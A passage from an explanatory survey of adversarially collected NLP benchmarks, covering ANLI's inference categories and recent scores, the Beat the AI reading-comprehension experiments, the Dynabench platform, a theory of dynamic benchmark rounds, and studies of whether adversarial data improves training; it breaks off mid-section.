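Developers can't tell from a low score alone what a model is bad at. In *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, Williams, Thrush and Kiela sorted all 3,200 development items by the kinds of inference they require. A linguistics expert spent several hundred hours labelling the items by hand, using 40 categories, and could assign an item to more than one. The expert applied a category only if a person would need that inference to reach the right label, so an item that merely contained a number did not count as numerical. A second expert labelled 300 of the items and agreed with the first expert 72% of the time on the broad categories.

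| Kind of inference | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical (quantities, dates, ages) | 40.8% | 38.5% | 20.3% |
| Basic (negation, comparison, cause and effect, idioms) | 31.4% | 41.2% | 50.2% |
| Reference (what a pronoun or name refers to) | 24.5% | 29.4% | 27.5% |
| Tricky (word order, wordplay, implied meaning) | 29.5% | 29.1% | 25.6% |
| Reasoning (outside facts, plausibility) | 58.4% | 62.7% | 63.9% |

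If retraining works as intended, writers should stop using tricks the new model has learned to handle. The drop in numerical items looks like an example, and Williams and colleagues suggest the round 2 model may have got better at numbers. They also point out that the texts changed. The opening lines of Wikipedia articles are full of dates, while only 3.5% of the items based on fiction required numerical inference.

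The change in texts seems to explain nearly all of the drop. Across all three rounds, 39.7% of the Wikipedia items were numerical. Given the percentages for rounds 1 and 2, about 40% of the 200 Wikipedia items in round 3 must have been numerical. On Wikipedia text, then, numerical items made up about the same share of the items that beat the model in round 3 as in round 1. The same calculation for basic inferences gives about 42% of the Wikipedia items in round 3. Their share rose between rounds 1 and 2 on similar texts, but most of the later increase came from the new sources.

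Williams and colleagues then tested five newer models that had trained on all of ANLI. Since accuracy was still low, they measured the average probability each model gave the right label. The best of the five, ALBERT-XXLarge, averaged between 0.61 and 0.64 on every broad category except tricky inferences, where it averaged 0.56. Inferences that involved facts about the world, working out which words refer to the same thing, negation, or changes in sentence structure remained difficult even though they were common in the data. The models also did badly on some rarer kinds, including counting, ages and idioms.

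Model performance depended more on the round than on the kind of inference. On numerical items, for example, ALBERT's average fell from 0.74 in round 1 to 0.57 in round 2. Within round 2, its averages for the five broad categories ranged only from 0.50 to 0.58. The categories evidently miss much of what makes an item hard for a model.

The five models also made similar mistakes. Their outputs correlated more strongly with one another (0.54 to 0.65) than with the answer key (0.36 to 0.47). This suggests that many models share the same gaps, although all five had trained on the same NLI data and could have learned the same errors from it.

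The answer key seems fairly sound, since the expert disagreed with it on 2% to 3% of items, but some answers are now out of date. One context describes a 2004 remake of the 1978 film Toolbox Murders, and the hypothesis is that Toolbox Murders is "both 41 years old and 15 years old". The key marks the hypothesis as following from the context, which was correct in 2019, but a model that uses the current year should now answer differently.

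### ANLI scores in 2026

In 2022, Williams and colleagues noted that GPT-3 had made hardly any progress on ANLI and that DeBERTa, one of the strongest models of the time, scored below 70%. More recent results come from Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, who averaged accuracy over the three rounds:

| Model | ANLI | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 77.9% | 71.8% |
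| Qwen3.8-27B | 75.2% | 88.9% |
| GPT-4o | 71.4% | 81.5% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 63.6% | 80.7% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 61.6% | 89.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 57.7% | 74.2% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 55.6% | 67.2% |
| RoBERTa | 56.1% | 87.8% |

ANLI has therefore lasted much longer than HellaSwag, which lost most of its difficulty within ten weeks. However, these scores probably understate what current models can do. Only Grok could reason before answering, and it was tested on just 400 items from each task. The others had to answer immediately, and some favoured one label whatever the question. Researchers had fine-tuned RoBERTa on hundreds of thousands of items from the same datasets, an advantage the newer models lacked.

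Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also removed every noun from the items to see how much the models depended on content. They measured the share of a model's margin over guessing that survived,

$$R = 100 \cdot \frac{s_{\text{without nouns}} - c}{s_{\text{intact}} - c},$$

where $s$ is accuracy and $c$ is the accuracy of guessing. All the systems that answered directly kept between 36% and 72% of their margin on MultiNLI, but only 14% to 29% on ANLI. Grok kept 43% and 38%. Without nouns, a pair often makes no sense to a person, so a high $R$ suggests that a model is using clues in the remaining words. By this measure, the attack rounds did produce items with fewer shortcuts. Some of the difference may come from the Wikipedia passages in ANLI, where the answer often depends on a name or a date.

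Memorisation doesn't seem to explain the newer models' scores. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched the public pretraining data of an OLMo model and found about 70% of the contexts from rounds 1 and 2, as expected for Wikipedia text, but only 1% to 4% of the longer hypotheses.

### Beat the AI: three adversaries, one procedure

ANLI changed the adversary, training data and texts between rounds, so its results can't isolate the effect of a stronger adversary. In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) varied the adversary and kept almost everything else the same. They collected questions about SQuAD's Wikipedia passages in three separate experiments, each with a different adversary. The adversaries were BERT-Large, RoBERTa-Large and BiDAF, an LSTM-based reading model that predates BERT. All three had trained on SQuAD, and none trained on the new questions during collection. The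 combined dataset is now called AdversarialQA.

A worker read a passage, wrote a question and highlighted the answer. The model then highlighted its own answer, and a program computed the F1 score for the overlap between the two. The model's answer counted as correct if the score was above 40%, so "New York City" was accepted when the worker had marked "New York". Otherwise, the question entered the dataset. The set collected against each model has 10,000 training, 1,000 validation and 1,000 test questions.

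| | BiDAF | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary's F1 on SQuAD | 77.5 | 90.3 | 93.6 |
| Share of questions that beat it | 59.4% | 47.1% | 44.0% |
| Average time per task of up to five questions | 552 s | 722 s | 686 s |
| Share of questions that checkers could answer | 88.0% | 85.4% | 82.6% |
| Human F1 on the test questions | 78.5 | 76.9 | 73.7 |

The workers beat RoBERTa less often than they beat BiDAF, but still did so with 44% of their questions. They took about 30% longer per task against BERT than against BiDAF, but were slightly faster against RoBERTa, the strongest model, than against BERT. Including training and screening the workers, the whole project cost about $27,000, or 75 cents per question, compared with 20 cents for SWAG. Of the 1,386 people who completed the training, 752 qualified, and the researchers later dismissed 99 of them for writing poor questions.

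Questions that beat stronger models were also harder for people. A question counted as answerable if at least one of three checkers gave an answer that matched the writer's, and the share that passed fell from 88.0% to 82.6%. Even after the researchers removed the questions that failed from the validation and test sets, human F1 was almost five points lower on the RoBERTa set than on the BiDAF set. They attribute this to more complex questions, but some of the questions may be ambiguous, since a vague question can also beat a strong model.

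Bartolo and colleagues also measured how much of the difficulty was specific to a single training run. They retrained each adversary on the same SQuAD data with different random seeds. The original models had answered none of their own test questions exactly right, while the retrained versions of BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa got 12%, 19% and 16% right. Most of the difficulty therefore came from the type of model and its training data, but a noticeable share disappeared with a new seed. The researchers recommended using ensembles as adversaries, as the ANLI team had done in its later rounds.

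### Questions from a weak adversary can train a strong model

To compare the sets as training data, the researchers trained each model on 10,000 questions from a single source. They tested it on SQuAD, on the three new sets and on two outside datasets. DROP contains many questions that require comparing quantities, and Natural Questions contains queries that people typed into Google. These are F1 scores averaged over ten runs:

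| Model | Trained on | SQuAD | BiDAF set | BERT set | RoBERTa set | DROP | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | SQuAD | 82.7 | 49.3 | 27.3 | 23.0 | 28.9 | 68.2 |
| BERT | BiDAF set | 80.6 | 61.1 | 48.8 | 42.5 | 50.6 | 69.8 |
| BERT | BERT set | 75.7 | 57.5 | 47.9 | 40.0 | 47.6 | 65.7 |
| BERT | RoBERTa set | 71.7 | 52.0 | 45.9 | 41.2 | 47.4 | 62.4 |
| RoBERTa | SQuAD | 82.8 | 53.8 | 34.0 | 22.1 | 39.4 | 62.8 |
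| RoBERTa | BiDAF set | 80.0 | 64.3 | 51.5 | 39.9 | 55.4 | 66.9 |
| RoBERTa | BERT set | 75.1 | 60.7 | 49.8 | 38.8 | 52.6 | 63.6 |
| RoBERTa | RoBERTa set | 72.1 | 57.1 | 49.5 | 41.0 | 51.2 | 61.6 |

RoBERTa scored 22.1 on the RoBERTa set after training on SQuAD, and 41.0 after training on other questions from the RoBERTa set. Training on questions that had fooled BiDAF, a much weaker model, raised its score to 39.9. Researchers can therefore keep using an adversarial training set after its adversary has become obsolete. The result also weakens the case for paying people to attack the strongest available model if the aim is better training data.

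The BiDAF set was the best of the three for most purposes. Models trained on data from stronger adversaries scored lower on SQuAD and Natural Questions, whose writers had no adversary to beat. Compared with training on SQuAD, training on the BiDAF set raised both models' scores on Natural Questions, while training on the RoBERTa set lowered them. The gains on DROP were much larger, but DROP's builders had also used BiDAF as an adversary, so DROP is a less independent test.

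An analysis of 100 questions from each source helps explain the pattern. The passage stated 57% of the answers almost word for word in SQuAD, but only 8% in the BiDAF set. Questions written against stronger models more often required outside knowledge or several steps of inference, which made them increasingly unlike ordinary questions. The BiDAF set also had the most comparison questions (11%, compared with 1% in the BERT set and 3% in the RoBERTa set), which may be why it was the best preparation for DROP.

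Mixing in ordinary questions removed most of the disadvantage of a strong adversary. When the researchers trained RoBERTa on all of SQuAD plus one of the new sets, it scored about 86.5 on SQuAD whichever set they added. The RoBERTa set became the most useful addition for the adversarial tests, by a small margin. On the RoBERTa test questions, for instance, the model scored 45.9 after training with that set and 42.4 with the BiDAF set.

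Not every model could learn from the new questions. BiDAF scored 54.3 on SQuAD after training on 10,000 ordinary questions, but only 20.9 after training on questions it had failed to answer (the BiDAF set). After that training, it still scored only 11.6 on the BiDAF set. A pretrained model has already learned a good deal of English before it trains on difficult questions, whereas BiDAF apparently needed easier questions to learn the task at all.

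The BiDAF set soon became less useful as a test. After training on SQuAD and all three new sets, RoBERTa scored 74.1 on it, close to the human score of 78.5. On the RoBERTa set, it scored 52.7, compared with 73.7 for people. BERT, with the same training, scored lower than RoBERTa on the BiDAF and BERT sets but slightly higher on the RoBERTa set, at 54.2.

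## Dynabench and the theory of continuing rounds (2021–2022)

The ANLI team stopped after three rounds and published fixed test sets, which later models could catch up with, as earlier models had with older benchmarks. In September 2020, Facebook (now Meta) launched Dynabench, a public website where it intended the rounds to continue indefinitely. In the launch post, *Introducing Dynabench* (2020), Meta AI researchers pointed out that models had taken about 18 years to reach human scores on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but only six on ImageNet and one on GLUE, a collection of language tests. They wrote that with Dynabench, "the process cannot saturate".

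Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) described the full proposal in *Dynabench*. A benchmark would be a continuing process in which people attack the best current models, and each model would be scored by how often the attacks succeed. Meta AI compared this to an oral exam, in which a student who has only memorised facts can't prepare for every question. Kiela and colleagues also argued that a model's average performance matters less than its worst case, because people will want to use such models in critical systems.

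### How the platform works

The procedure is close to ANLI's, but it covers many tasks and has no planned last round:

1. The researcher who runs a task (the task owner) chooses one or more of the strongest available models as targets, and the platform runs them on its servers.
2. A writer opens the task in a web browser and writes an example that the target should get wrong. In a sentiment task, this could be a glowing restaurant review which says that the tacos are "to die for" and that it "stinks" not to be able to return soon.
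3. As in ANLI, the writer sees the model's probabilities and can explain why it failed, and other people check the examples that fooled it. The website can also estimate how much each word contributed to the answer.
4. The owner periodically releases the examples for training and testing. When newer models get most or all of the old examples right, a new round begins with those models as targets.

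Task owners could bring in paid crowd workers, but Kiela and colleagues wanted linguists to do much of the writing. In ANLI's later rounds, fewer than one in ten of the crowd workers' hypotheses had fooled the model, and experts would presumably do better. For volunteers, the platform had a leaderboard of the people who fooled models most often, and the team planned to add badges.

The score is the verified model error rate, the number of model errors that other people confirm divided by the number of examples. Meta AI considered this a better measure than accuracy on a fixed test because it records how a model does when it interacts with people. But the rate also depends on who writes the examples, how many tries they get and what instructions they follow. Kiela and colleagues expected linguists to produce a much higher error rate than crowd workers against the same model. Two models' rates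 are therefore comparable only if similar writers attack both under the same rules. The rate also doesn't measure how often a model fails with ordinary users, who aren't trying to make it fail.

### The first four tasks

By the time of the 2021 paper, the four tasks stood as follows:

| Task | Verified model error rate | Examples | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 43.9% | 41,255 | 4 |
| Sentiment | 35.0% | 19,975 | 3 |
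| Question answering | 33.7% | 36,406 | 2 |
| NLI | 33.2% | 170,294 | 4 |

Kiela and colleagues took these rates as a clear sign that language processing was far from solved, but warned that the tasks might not be comparable because they used different interfaces and models.

At least two of the rates can't apply to all the examples listed beside them. ANLI's three original rounds supplied 169,265 of the NLI examples, and the verified model error rate in those rounds was between 8% and 18%. The question-answering total includes the 36,000 questions from *Beat the AI*, all of which had beaten an adversary model. The two rates probably come from the newest rounds, which had added only about 1,000 and 400 examples.

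For NLI, the fourth round targeted two models with different architectures so that the examples would be less tailored to a single model. For question answering, the new target was a RoBERTa model trained on SQuAD and the *Beat the AI* questions.

Many researchers considered the sentiment task, classifying a text as positive, negative or neutral, to be solved. The team compared two ways of collecting examples. Some workers wrote sentences from scratch, while others edited a sentence from a real review until the model misclassified it. The workers who edited reviews generally made substantial changes, and their sentences were more varied than those written from scratch.

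The hate speech team hired and trained its own analysts because the subject was too complex for crowd workers. The first target was a RoBERTa model trained on 470,000 hateful and abusive statements, and the team retrained it after each round. For about half of the entries in the last three rounds, the analysts wrote a second version with the smallest change that would reverse the label, as a precaution against a model learning the habits of a small group of writers. The error rate fell over the four rounds, and the final model scored 94% on HateCheck, a separate set of diagnostic tests. That is better evidence than a score on the team's own examples, but Kiela and colleagues did not report how well a model trained on the same amount of ordinary new data would have done.

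### Objections and replies

Kiela and colleagues devoted a large part of their paper to objections and accepted several of them. They agreed, for instance, that there was a real risk of people writing unnatural text when trying to fool a model. Having writers start from real reviews helps a little. Their main remedy was to combine adversarial examples with ordinary ones, which had worked in *Beat the AI*, although they noted that it might stop working if one kind greatly outnumbered the other.

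Progress may also become cyclical if writers concentrate on the latest model's weakness while newer models lose abilities that older ones had. Kiela and colleagues recommended testing every model on all earlier rounds and on good fixed test sets, perhaps with more weight on recent rounds. They were confident that, if older rounds stayed in use, "any model biases will be fixed in the limit" by writers who exploit them. They gave no proof of this, and the theoretical work described below casts doubt on it.

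Kiela and colleagues could not fully answer the objection that a dataset can't take account of models that don't exist yet. They proposed using an ensemble of different architectures as the target, assuming that current models taken together were good enough to stand in for future ones. HellaSwag gives reason to doubt this, since it lost most of its difficulty within ten weeks despite its strong filter. An ensemble might have kept it difficult for longer, but Kiela and colleagues conceded that there was no guarantee.

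A changing benchmark also makes it hard to compare results from different years. Kiela and colleagues replied that machine translation researchers already accept this, since their annual contest uses a new test set each time and nobody compares scores across years. If developers uploaded their models, the platform could also run old models on new rounds and new models on old ones. That would make scores on stored examples easier to compare, though each round would still be biased against the models it was written to fool. Comparing live error rates would still require people to attack the old models again.

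All four tasks had a definite right answer, so the platform could check immediately whether the model had failed. A program can't easily do this when the model writes free text. Kiela and colleagues suggested turning such tasks into multiple choice or asking the human writer whether the model's answer was good enough, and left the problem to further research.

The last objection was cost. A validated example cost about $0.50 for SNLI and $0.64 for MultiNLI, compared with close to $1.00 for ANLI. The cost also rises each round because writers need more attempts to beat a better model. Kiela and colleagues bet that adversarial test sets would stay useful for long enough to justify the extra money. ANLI has since outlasted HellaSwag by years, which supports their view, although one dataset isn't enough to prove it.

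Software can also help question writers beat the target model more often and in less time. In the lecture slides *Rethinking Benchmarking in AI*, Kiela (2022) reported on writers who worked with a language model trained on earlier adversarial questions. The model proposed questions, and the interface also suggested which answer to ask about. These writers beat the target model with 6.08% of their questions and took 43.8 seconds per question, compared with 0.63% and 56.3 seconds in ordinary collection.

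### From attack rounds to hosting competitions

Facebook AI's *Dynaboard* (2021), announced in May, added a service for evaluating models on the platform's website. In September, Facebook AI (2021) described how outside researchers could request and run their own tasks, in addition to the platform's existing four. Anyone could upload a model to such a task, and once evaluated, the model could serve as a target for writers. Kiela's 2022 slides list other datasets from the platform, including hateful messages that use emoji and questions about images.

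By 2022, Dynabench was moving to MLCommons, an industry consortium best known for its speed tests of AI hardware. MLCommons formed a working group to develop the platform and reported more than 1,800 registered users and 500,000 examples, nearly twice the total in the 2021 paper. A notice on Facebook Research's old *Dynabench* code repository directs visitors to a new one run by MLCommons. In an announcement of a workshop on the method in July 2022, MLCommons acknowledged that the collected examples often represent "unusual corner cases" and need real-world data alongside them.

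The new owners also wanted Dynabench to host other kinds of competition, starting with DataPerf, a set of contests in choosing and improving training data. The BabyLM Challenge, a contest to train language models on small amounts of the kind of text children encounter, also used the platform. According to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), every entry went through Dynabench, and the organisers chose it because its leaderboards would keep accepting entries after the contest ended. For this contest, the platform only collected and displayed the models' scores on existing tests, and nobody attacked the models.

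MLCommons later merged the Dynabench and DataPerf groups into one for research on data-centric machine learning. Its announcement of the merger cites a paper from the end of 2023. In January 2026, the new group's web page, *Data-centric ML*, still listed Dynabench as its platform and dynamic adversarial data collection as one of its approaches. The group's goals included finding a sustainable way to pay for the research. Even a process that "cannot saturate" needs funding for each new round. There is no clear public sign that Dynabench collected a new adversarial round in 2025 or 2026, or that MLCommons has shut it down.

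### A mathematical model of the rounds

Suppose the money never ran out. Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, asked whether models would then keep improving.

Their model starts with a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of all the inputs that matter and a function $f$ that gives the right label for each. Ordinary data collection supplies a starting distribution $\mathcal{D}_0$, which may underrepresent important kinds of input. Each round $t$ then has three steps:

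$$h_t = \mathcal{A}(\mathcal{D}_t), \qquad \overline{\mathcal{D}}_t = \mathcal{D}\,|_{\,h_t(x) \neq f(x)}, \qquad \mathcal{D}_{t+1} = \mathrm{mix}(\mathcal{D}_0, \overline{\mathcal{D}}_0, \dots, \overline{\mathcal{D}}_t).$$

Developers train a model $h_t$ on the current data $\mathcal{D}_t$ by some method $\mathcal{A}$. Writers then find inputs that $h_t$ gets wrong, each in proportion to how common it is in $\mathcal{D}$. The organisers then mix these mistakes in equal parts with the original data and the mistakes from every earlier round. Shirali and colleagues judged the process by how often the majority vote of all the models is wrong on $\mathcal{D}$.

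They assumed that training is imperfect but leaves each model wrong on at most a share $\epsilon$ of its training data. If $\epsilon$ is 5%, the first model is already at least 95% accurate on $\mathcal{D}_0$. But the remaining 5% may contain the inputs that matter most in practice, so the benchmark is useful only if it brings the error well below $\epsilon$.

With perfect training ($\epsilon = 0$), three models are enough for their majority vote to always be right. No model repeats a mistake that is in its training data, so no two models are ever wrong about the same input.

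With imperfect training, three models still help a good deal. Assume for simplicity that $\mathcal{D}_0$ is the same as $\mathcal{D}$. The first model is wrong on at most $\epsilon$ of it. Half of the second model's training data consists of the first model's mistakes. Since its error on the whole mixture is at most $\epsilon$, its error on either half is at most $2\epsilon$. The third model trains on three equal parts and is wrong on at most $3\epsilon$ of each. The majority is wrong only where at least two of the models are wrong together, and adding up the three pairs gives at most

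$$\epsilon \cdot 2\epsilon + \epsilon \cdot 3\epsilon + 2\epsilon \cdot 3\epsilon = 11\epsilon^2.$$

If $\epsilon$ is 1%, the vote is wrong at most 0.11% of the time, and if $\epsilon$ is 5%, at most 2.75%. When $\epsilon$ is above about 9%, the formula no longer guarantees that the vote is more accurate than a single model. When $\mathcal{D}_0$ differs from $\mathcal{D}$, the limit is higher by an amount that depends on the distance between them.

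Shirali and colleagues then proved that further rounds can't guarantee much more. For any number of rounds and any weighting of the data and the votes, there are cases in which every model meets the requirement but the vote is still wrong on at least $\epsilon^2/8$ of the inputs.

They summarise this by saying that progress can stall after three rounds, but they are counting rounds of training, and writers only have to attack the first two of the three models. The result also concerns how the error shrinks as $\epsilon$ does, and $11\epsilon^2$ is 88 times as large as $\epsilon^2/8$. The proofs therefore do not rule out a useful improvement between those two values from a fourth or tenth round.

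### An example of regions that reopen

A small example, constructed like the general case in the proof, shows how the process gets stuck. Suppose there are 800 equally common kinds of question and each model may be wrong on up to 10% of its training data.

| Model | Kinds of question it gets wrong | Error on its own training data |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 to 20 | 2.5% |
| 2nd | 1, and 21 to 39 | 3.8% |
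| 3rd | 1, and 40 to 58 | 4.2% |
| 20th | 1, and 363 to 381 | 4.9% |
| 21st | 1 to 20 again | 9.4% |

The writers find all 20 kinds of example that the first model gets wrong, and these kinds make up half of the second model's training data. The second model gets 19 of them right but still fails on kind 1, which adds little to its error because kind 1 makes up only a twentieth of that half. It also fails on 19 new kinds. The third model gets those right, but it fails on another 19 and still fails on kind 1. This pattern continues until the 20th model.

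The 21st model then loses what the second had learned. The questions that beat the first model are still in the training data, but they are now only one of 21 equal parts. A model can get that entire part wrong, along with every other question of kind 1, and still be within the 10% limit. Later models can lose what other earlier models had learned in the same way.

From the third model on, the majority vote is right about everything except kind 1, because only a few models fail on any other kind. Its error is 0.125%, which is exactly $\epsilon^2/8$, and never falls further. Each model still gets 2.5% of all questions wrong, as the first one did. Writers find real mistakes in every round, so the organisers would see a steady supply of new examples without any progress.

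This is a worst case, since the example's models fail in the least helpful way the rules allow. Shirali and colleagues therefore simulated the process to see whether ordinary training runs into the same trouble. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and 50,000 pairs from SNLI. From each, they kept only the items that one small neural network had classified correctly, so that a network of that kind could get a perfect score. They then trained new networks of the same design in sequence, each time giving more weight to the items that earlier ones had got wrong. They repeated this 100 times for the photographs and 50 times for SNLI.

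The majority vote's error levelled off above zero in both cases, although it fluctuated more on SNLI. Runs that were ahead early tended to stay ahead. Shirali and colleagues measured how closely each run resembled the worst case by checking how many of the mistakes shared by two models the majority also made. This measure correlated with the final error at 0.46 after four rounds on the photographs and at 0.68 after six rounds on SNLI. The vote's own error at those points predicted the final error poorly.

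The same mechanism therefore seems to occur in ordinary training. But the networks were tiny, and no people took part. The program could only reweight items in a fixed collection, whereas a writer who notices that a model still fails on some kind of question can write many more like it.

### Wrong labels accumulate

So far, every input has had one correct label. Shirali and colleagues also considered the case in which a share $\delta$ of the inputs has random labels, because people disagree about them or mislabeled them. With two possible labels, any model gets half of these inputs "wrong". If $\delta$ is larger than $\epsilon$, these false errors can easily outnumber the model's real ones.

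Suppose 10% of the labels are random and the first model is otherwise 99% accurate. It appears to fail on 5% of the inputs because of the random labels and on at most 1% because of real mistakes, so at least five-sixths of the apparent failures are noise. After the organisers mix these failures in equal parts with the original data, inputs with random labels make up at least 47% of the second model's training data, up from 10%.

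Shirali and colleagues proved that such inputs remain a substantial share of the data for a number of rounds proportional to $\delta/\epsilon$. A more accurate training method makes this worse because it leaves fewer real mistakes to dilute the noise. Models trained on this data may then do unexpectedly badly on inputs with a clear answer.

ANLI showed early signs of this effect, since its checkers upheld a smaller share of the model's apparent errors after the first round. The theory doesn't account for checkers, and a good check removes many doubtful items before they reach the dataset. It can't remove all of them, because two checkers may agree with a writer by chance or share a reading of an ambiguous sentence that other people would dispute.

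### More progress from a hierarchy

To organise the rounds better, Shirali and colleagues also proposed a hierarchical design. Developers train three models in sequence as before and combine them by majority vote. Writers then attack the combined model rather than the three models separately. The organisers add its mistakes to the starting data, and developers use this data to train a second sequence of three models, which they combine in the same way. For the third sequence, the starting data includes the mistakes of both earlier combined models. The final answer is a majority vote of the three combined models.

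They proved that the final error is at most on the order of $\epsilon^3$, compared with $\epsilon^2$ for the simple sequence. They had hoped for $\epsilon^4$, since each layer might have squared the error of the one below, but found cases in which the error is at least $\epsilon^3/2$.

The hierarchy's advantage is guaranteed only when training is already very accurate. When $\mathcal{D}_0$ and $\mathcal{D}$ are the same, the proof gives an upper bound of $543\epsilon^3$, which is lower than $11\epsilon^2$ only if $\epsilon$ is below about 2%. At 1%, the hierarchy roughly halves the bound, from 0.11% to about 0.05%. At 5%, its bound is 6.8%, which is worse than the guarantee for a single model. A tighter proof might lower these constants.

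The design requires developers to train nine models one after another. Running the three sequences at the same time would not work, because different groups of writers might report the same weaknesses. A third layer would require 27 models, and even the longest experiment with real writers had only 20 rounds. Shirali and colleagues also considered feeding the writers' findings directly into one model that becomes more complex with every round. In theory its error goes to zero, but the methods they examined were either too slow or required too much computation.

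### Where real collection differs

Some of the theory's assumptions are generous, which makes its negative results stronger. Real writers find only a few of a model's mistakes, usually the easiest to think of, and never a representative sample. The theory also leaves out the difficulty of learning from a limited number of examples. If progress can stall under ideal conditions, a real benchmark has no guarantee of doing better.

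The theory also holds $\epsilon$ constant across rounds, which makes it less relevant to real rounds, where organisers switch to better models when they can. The ANLI team replaced BERT with RoBERTa after one round, which in the theory's terms lowers $\epsilon$ and therefore the level at which progress stalls.

Real writers also invent sentences that would hardly ever occur elsewhere, so the data can drift away from the inputs that matter. The theory rules out this drift by assuming that examples come from a fixed distribution $\mathcal{D}$.

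The majority vote is perhaps the largest difference between the theory and practice. In ANLI and in the hate speech task on Dynabench, the developers trained a new model on the data from all the rounds so far and dropped the old models. The theoretical guarantee for that approach is much weaker. The original data makes up only $1/(t+1)$ of the mixture for model $h_t$, so the model may be wrong on up to $(t+1)\epsilon$ of that data. With $\epsilon$ at 1%, this limit is 3% for the third model and 20% for the twentieth. Organisers can prevent this increase by giving ordinary data a fixed, large share of every mixture, which is close to what Kiela and colleagues recommended for other reasons. The worst-case limit of $\epsilon^2/8$ would still apply, because it holds for any choice of weights.

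## Does training on successive rounds make models more robust? (2021–2023)

Shirali and colleagues proved that attack rounds can stop helping in the worst case, but not what happens in a typical one. ANLI and *Beat the AI* couldn't settle this because neither had a proper control group. To measure what an adversary adds, researchers need to have similar people write about the same texts with and without a live model, then train on equal amounts of data from each group. Two teams ran such comparisons in 2021. One found that adversarial questions were worse training data for most purposes, while the other found that adversarial data was better after enough rounds.

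### A randomised experiment with one round

Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, randomly assigned Mechanical Turk workers to three groups that wrote questions about the same passages, the first 100 words of each of 10,000 Wikipedia articles. One group tried to write questions that BERT-Large would get wrong, one did the same with ELECTRA-Large (another pretrained language model), and the third wrote without a model. For each passage, a writer composed five questions, highlighted the answers and earned $0.75. Writers working against a model earned another $0.15 for each question it got wrong, so they could double their pay. Over seven months, 741 people wrote about 150,000 questions, and the project cost about $50,000.

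The researchers then picked out the passages on which BERT had failed at least once and counted the questions that had fooled it. From these passages they made three training sets of 11,330 questions, with the same number of questions per passage in each:

- the questions that had fooled BERT
- a random sample from the writers who faced BERT, whether or not the questions had fooled it
- a random sample from the writers who had no model.

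They made three similar sets of 14,556 questions for ELECTRA. They fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA on each set and tested them on the validation questions from *Beat the AI* and on MRQA, a collection of twelve question-answering datasets on material including biomedical articles, news, school exams and quiz questions.

The table shows how often RoBERTa's answer matched the key exactly, averaged over ten training runs, for the three sets built around BERT. The first three rows are from *Beat the AI* and the rest are from MRQA.

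| Test | Trained on questions that fooled BERT | Trained on a random sample from the same writers | Trained on questions written without a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF set | 46.3% | 48.0% | 40.0% |
| BERT set | 30.2% | 31.3% | 20.0% |
| RoBERTa set | 21.9% | 21.3% | 12.8% |
| DROP | 34.1% | 38.1% | 24.4% |
| Natural Questions | 41.6% | 48.1% | 47.9% |
| BioASQ | 35.6% | 40.4% | 41.3% |
| NewsQA | 33.8% | 39.5% | 44.0% |
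| TriviaQA | 37.0% | 43.3% | 47.0% |
| SearchQA | 15.3% | 17.0% | 24.9% |
| Average of all twelve MRQA datasets | 38.0% | 42.6% | 43.9% |

On the adversarial tests from *Beat the AI*, RoBERTa scored 6 to 10 points higher after training on the questions that fooled BERT than after training on ordinary ones. But on MRQA, the model trained on the adversarial questions scored lower on eleven of the twelve datasets, and about six points lower on average. The exception was DROP, whose builders had also used an adversary model.

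BERT and ELECTRA benefited less from training on the questions that fooled BERT. They scored at most about two points higher on the BERT and RoBERTa sets than after training on ordinary questions, and three to five points lower on the BiDAF set. BERT also did worse on all twelve MRQA datasets, by about ten points on average. When ELECTRA was the adversary, RoBERTa's results followed the same pattern but were less extreme. It gained four to six points on *Beat the AI* and lost about two points on average on MRQA.

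Developers would normally add new questions to the data they already have. In *Beat the AI*, mixing in ordinary questions had removed most of the harm. Here, RoBERTa averaged 46.6% on MRQA after training on 23,100 existing questions from Natural Questions. Adding the questions that fooled BERT lowered its average to 42.2%, while adding the random sample raised it to 47.0% and adding ordinary new questions raised it to 47.7%. The results of the two studies may differ because adversarial questions made up about a tenth of the mixture in *Beat the AI* and a third of it here.

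### Trying to fool a model and succeeding

Models usually did better after training on the random samples than on the questions that had fooled the adversary. Kaushik and colleagues took this as a sign that asking people to fool a model matters more than whether they succeed. But the two training sets overlap heavily. The 11,330 questions that fooled BERT come from 3,412 passages, an average of 3.3 of the five questions written for each passage, so roughly two-thirds of the random sample must have fooled BERT. Replacing about a third of the fooling questions with ones BERT could answer raised RoBERTa's MRQA average by more than four points.

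One likely cause is that the questions that fooled BERT cover a narrower range. BERT seems to have been good at finding dates and names, so questions about them rarely fooled it, and writers may have learned to avoid them. Each validation set had 1,130 questions, of which 148 began with "when" in the ordinary set, 103 in the random sample and 50 in the set that fooled BERT. A model trained only on the questions that fooled BERT sees few of the simple factual questions that are common in other datasets. Numerical reasoning was required by 7 of 100 questions sampled from the ordinary set, 18 of 100 from the random sample and 11 of 100 from the set that fooled BERT. This difference may explain why adversarial training helped on DROP, where many questions involve numbers.

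Another cause may be questions with a wrong answer in the key, although the researchers did not test this. Such questions tend to end up among those that fooled the model, and other workers checked only about 20% of all questions. The researchers discarded all of a writer's work if at least a fifth of the checked questions were faulty. In ANLI, other workers confirmed every model failure, and the items that fooled the model were better training data than the rest, at least on ANLI's own test sets.

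### Twenty rounds on ten passages

Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, suspected that earlier projects had stopped too soon. One round exposes only a few of a model's weaknesses, but many rounds together might cover most of what a task requires. Twenty rounds on the scale of ANLI would have been far too slow and expensive, so they scaled down the task. Their premises were just ten paragraphs from Project Gutenberg, an online library of old books, on subjects such as how sound travels and Michael Faraday's family. They also merged "neutral" and "contradiction" into one label, so writers and models only had to decide whether a hypothesis follows from the passage.

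Three separate groups of about 100 to 120 workers each wrote hypotheses for 20 rounds. One group had no model, one faced the same RoBERTa model throughout, and one faced a RoBERTa model that the team updated after every round. A round for the third group went as follows:

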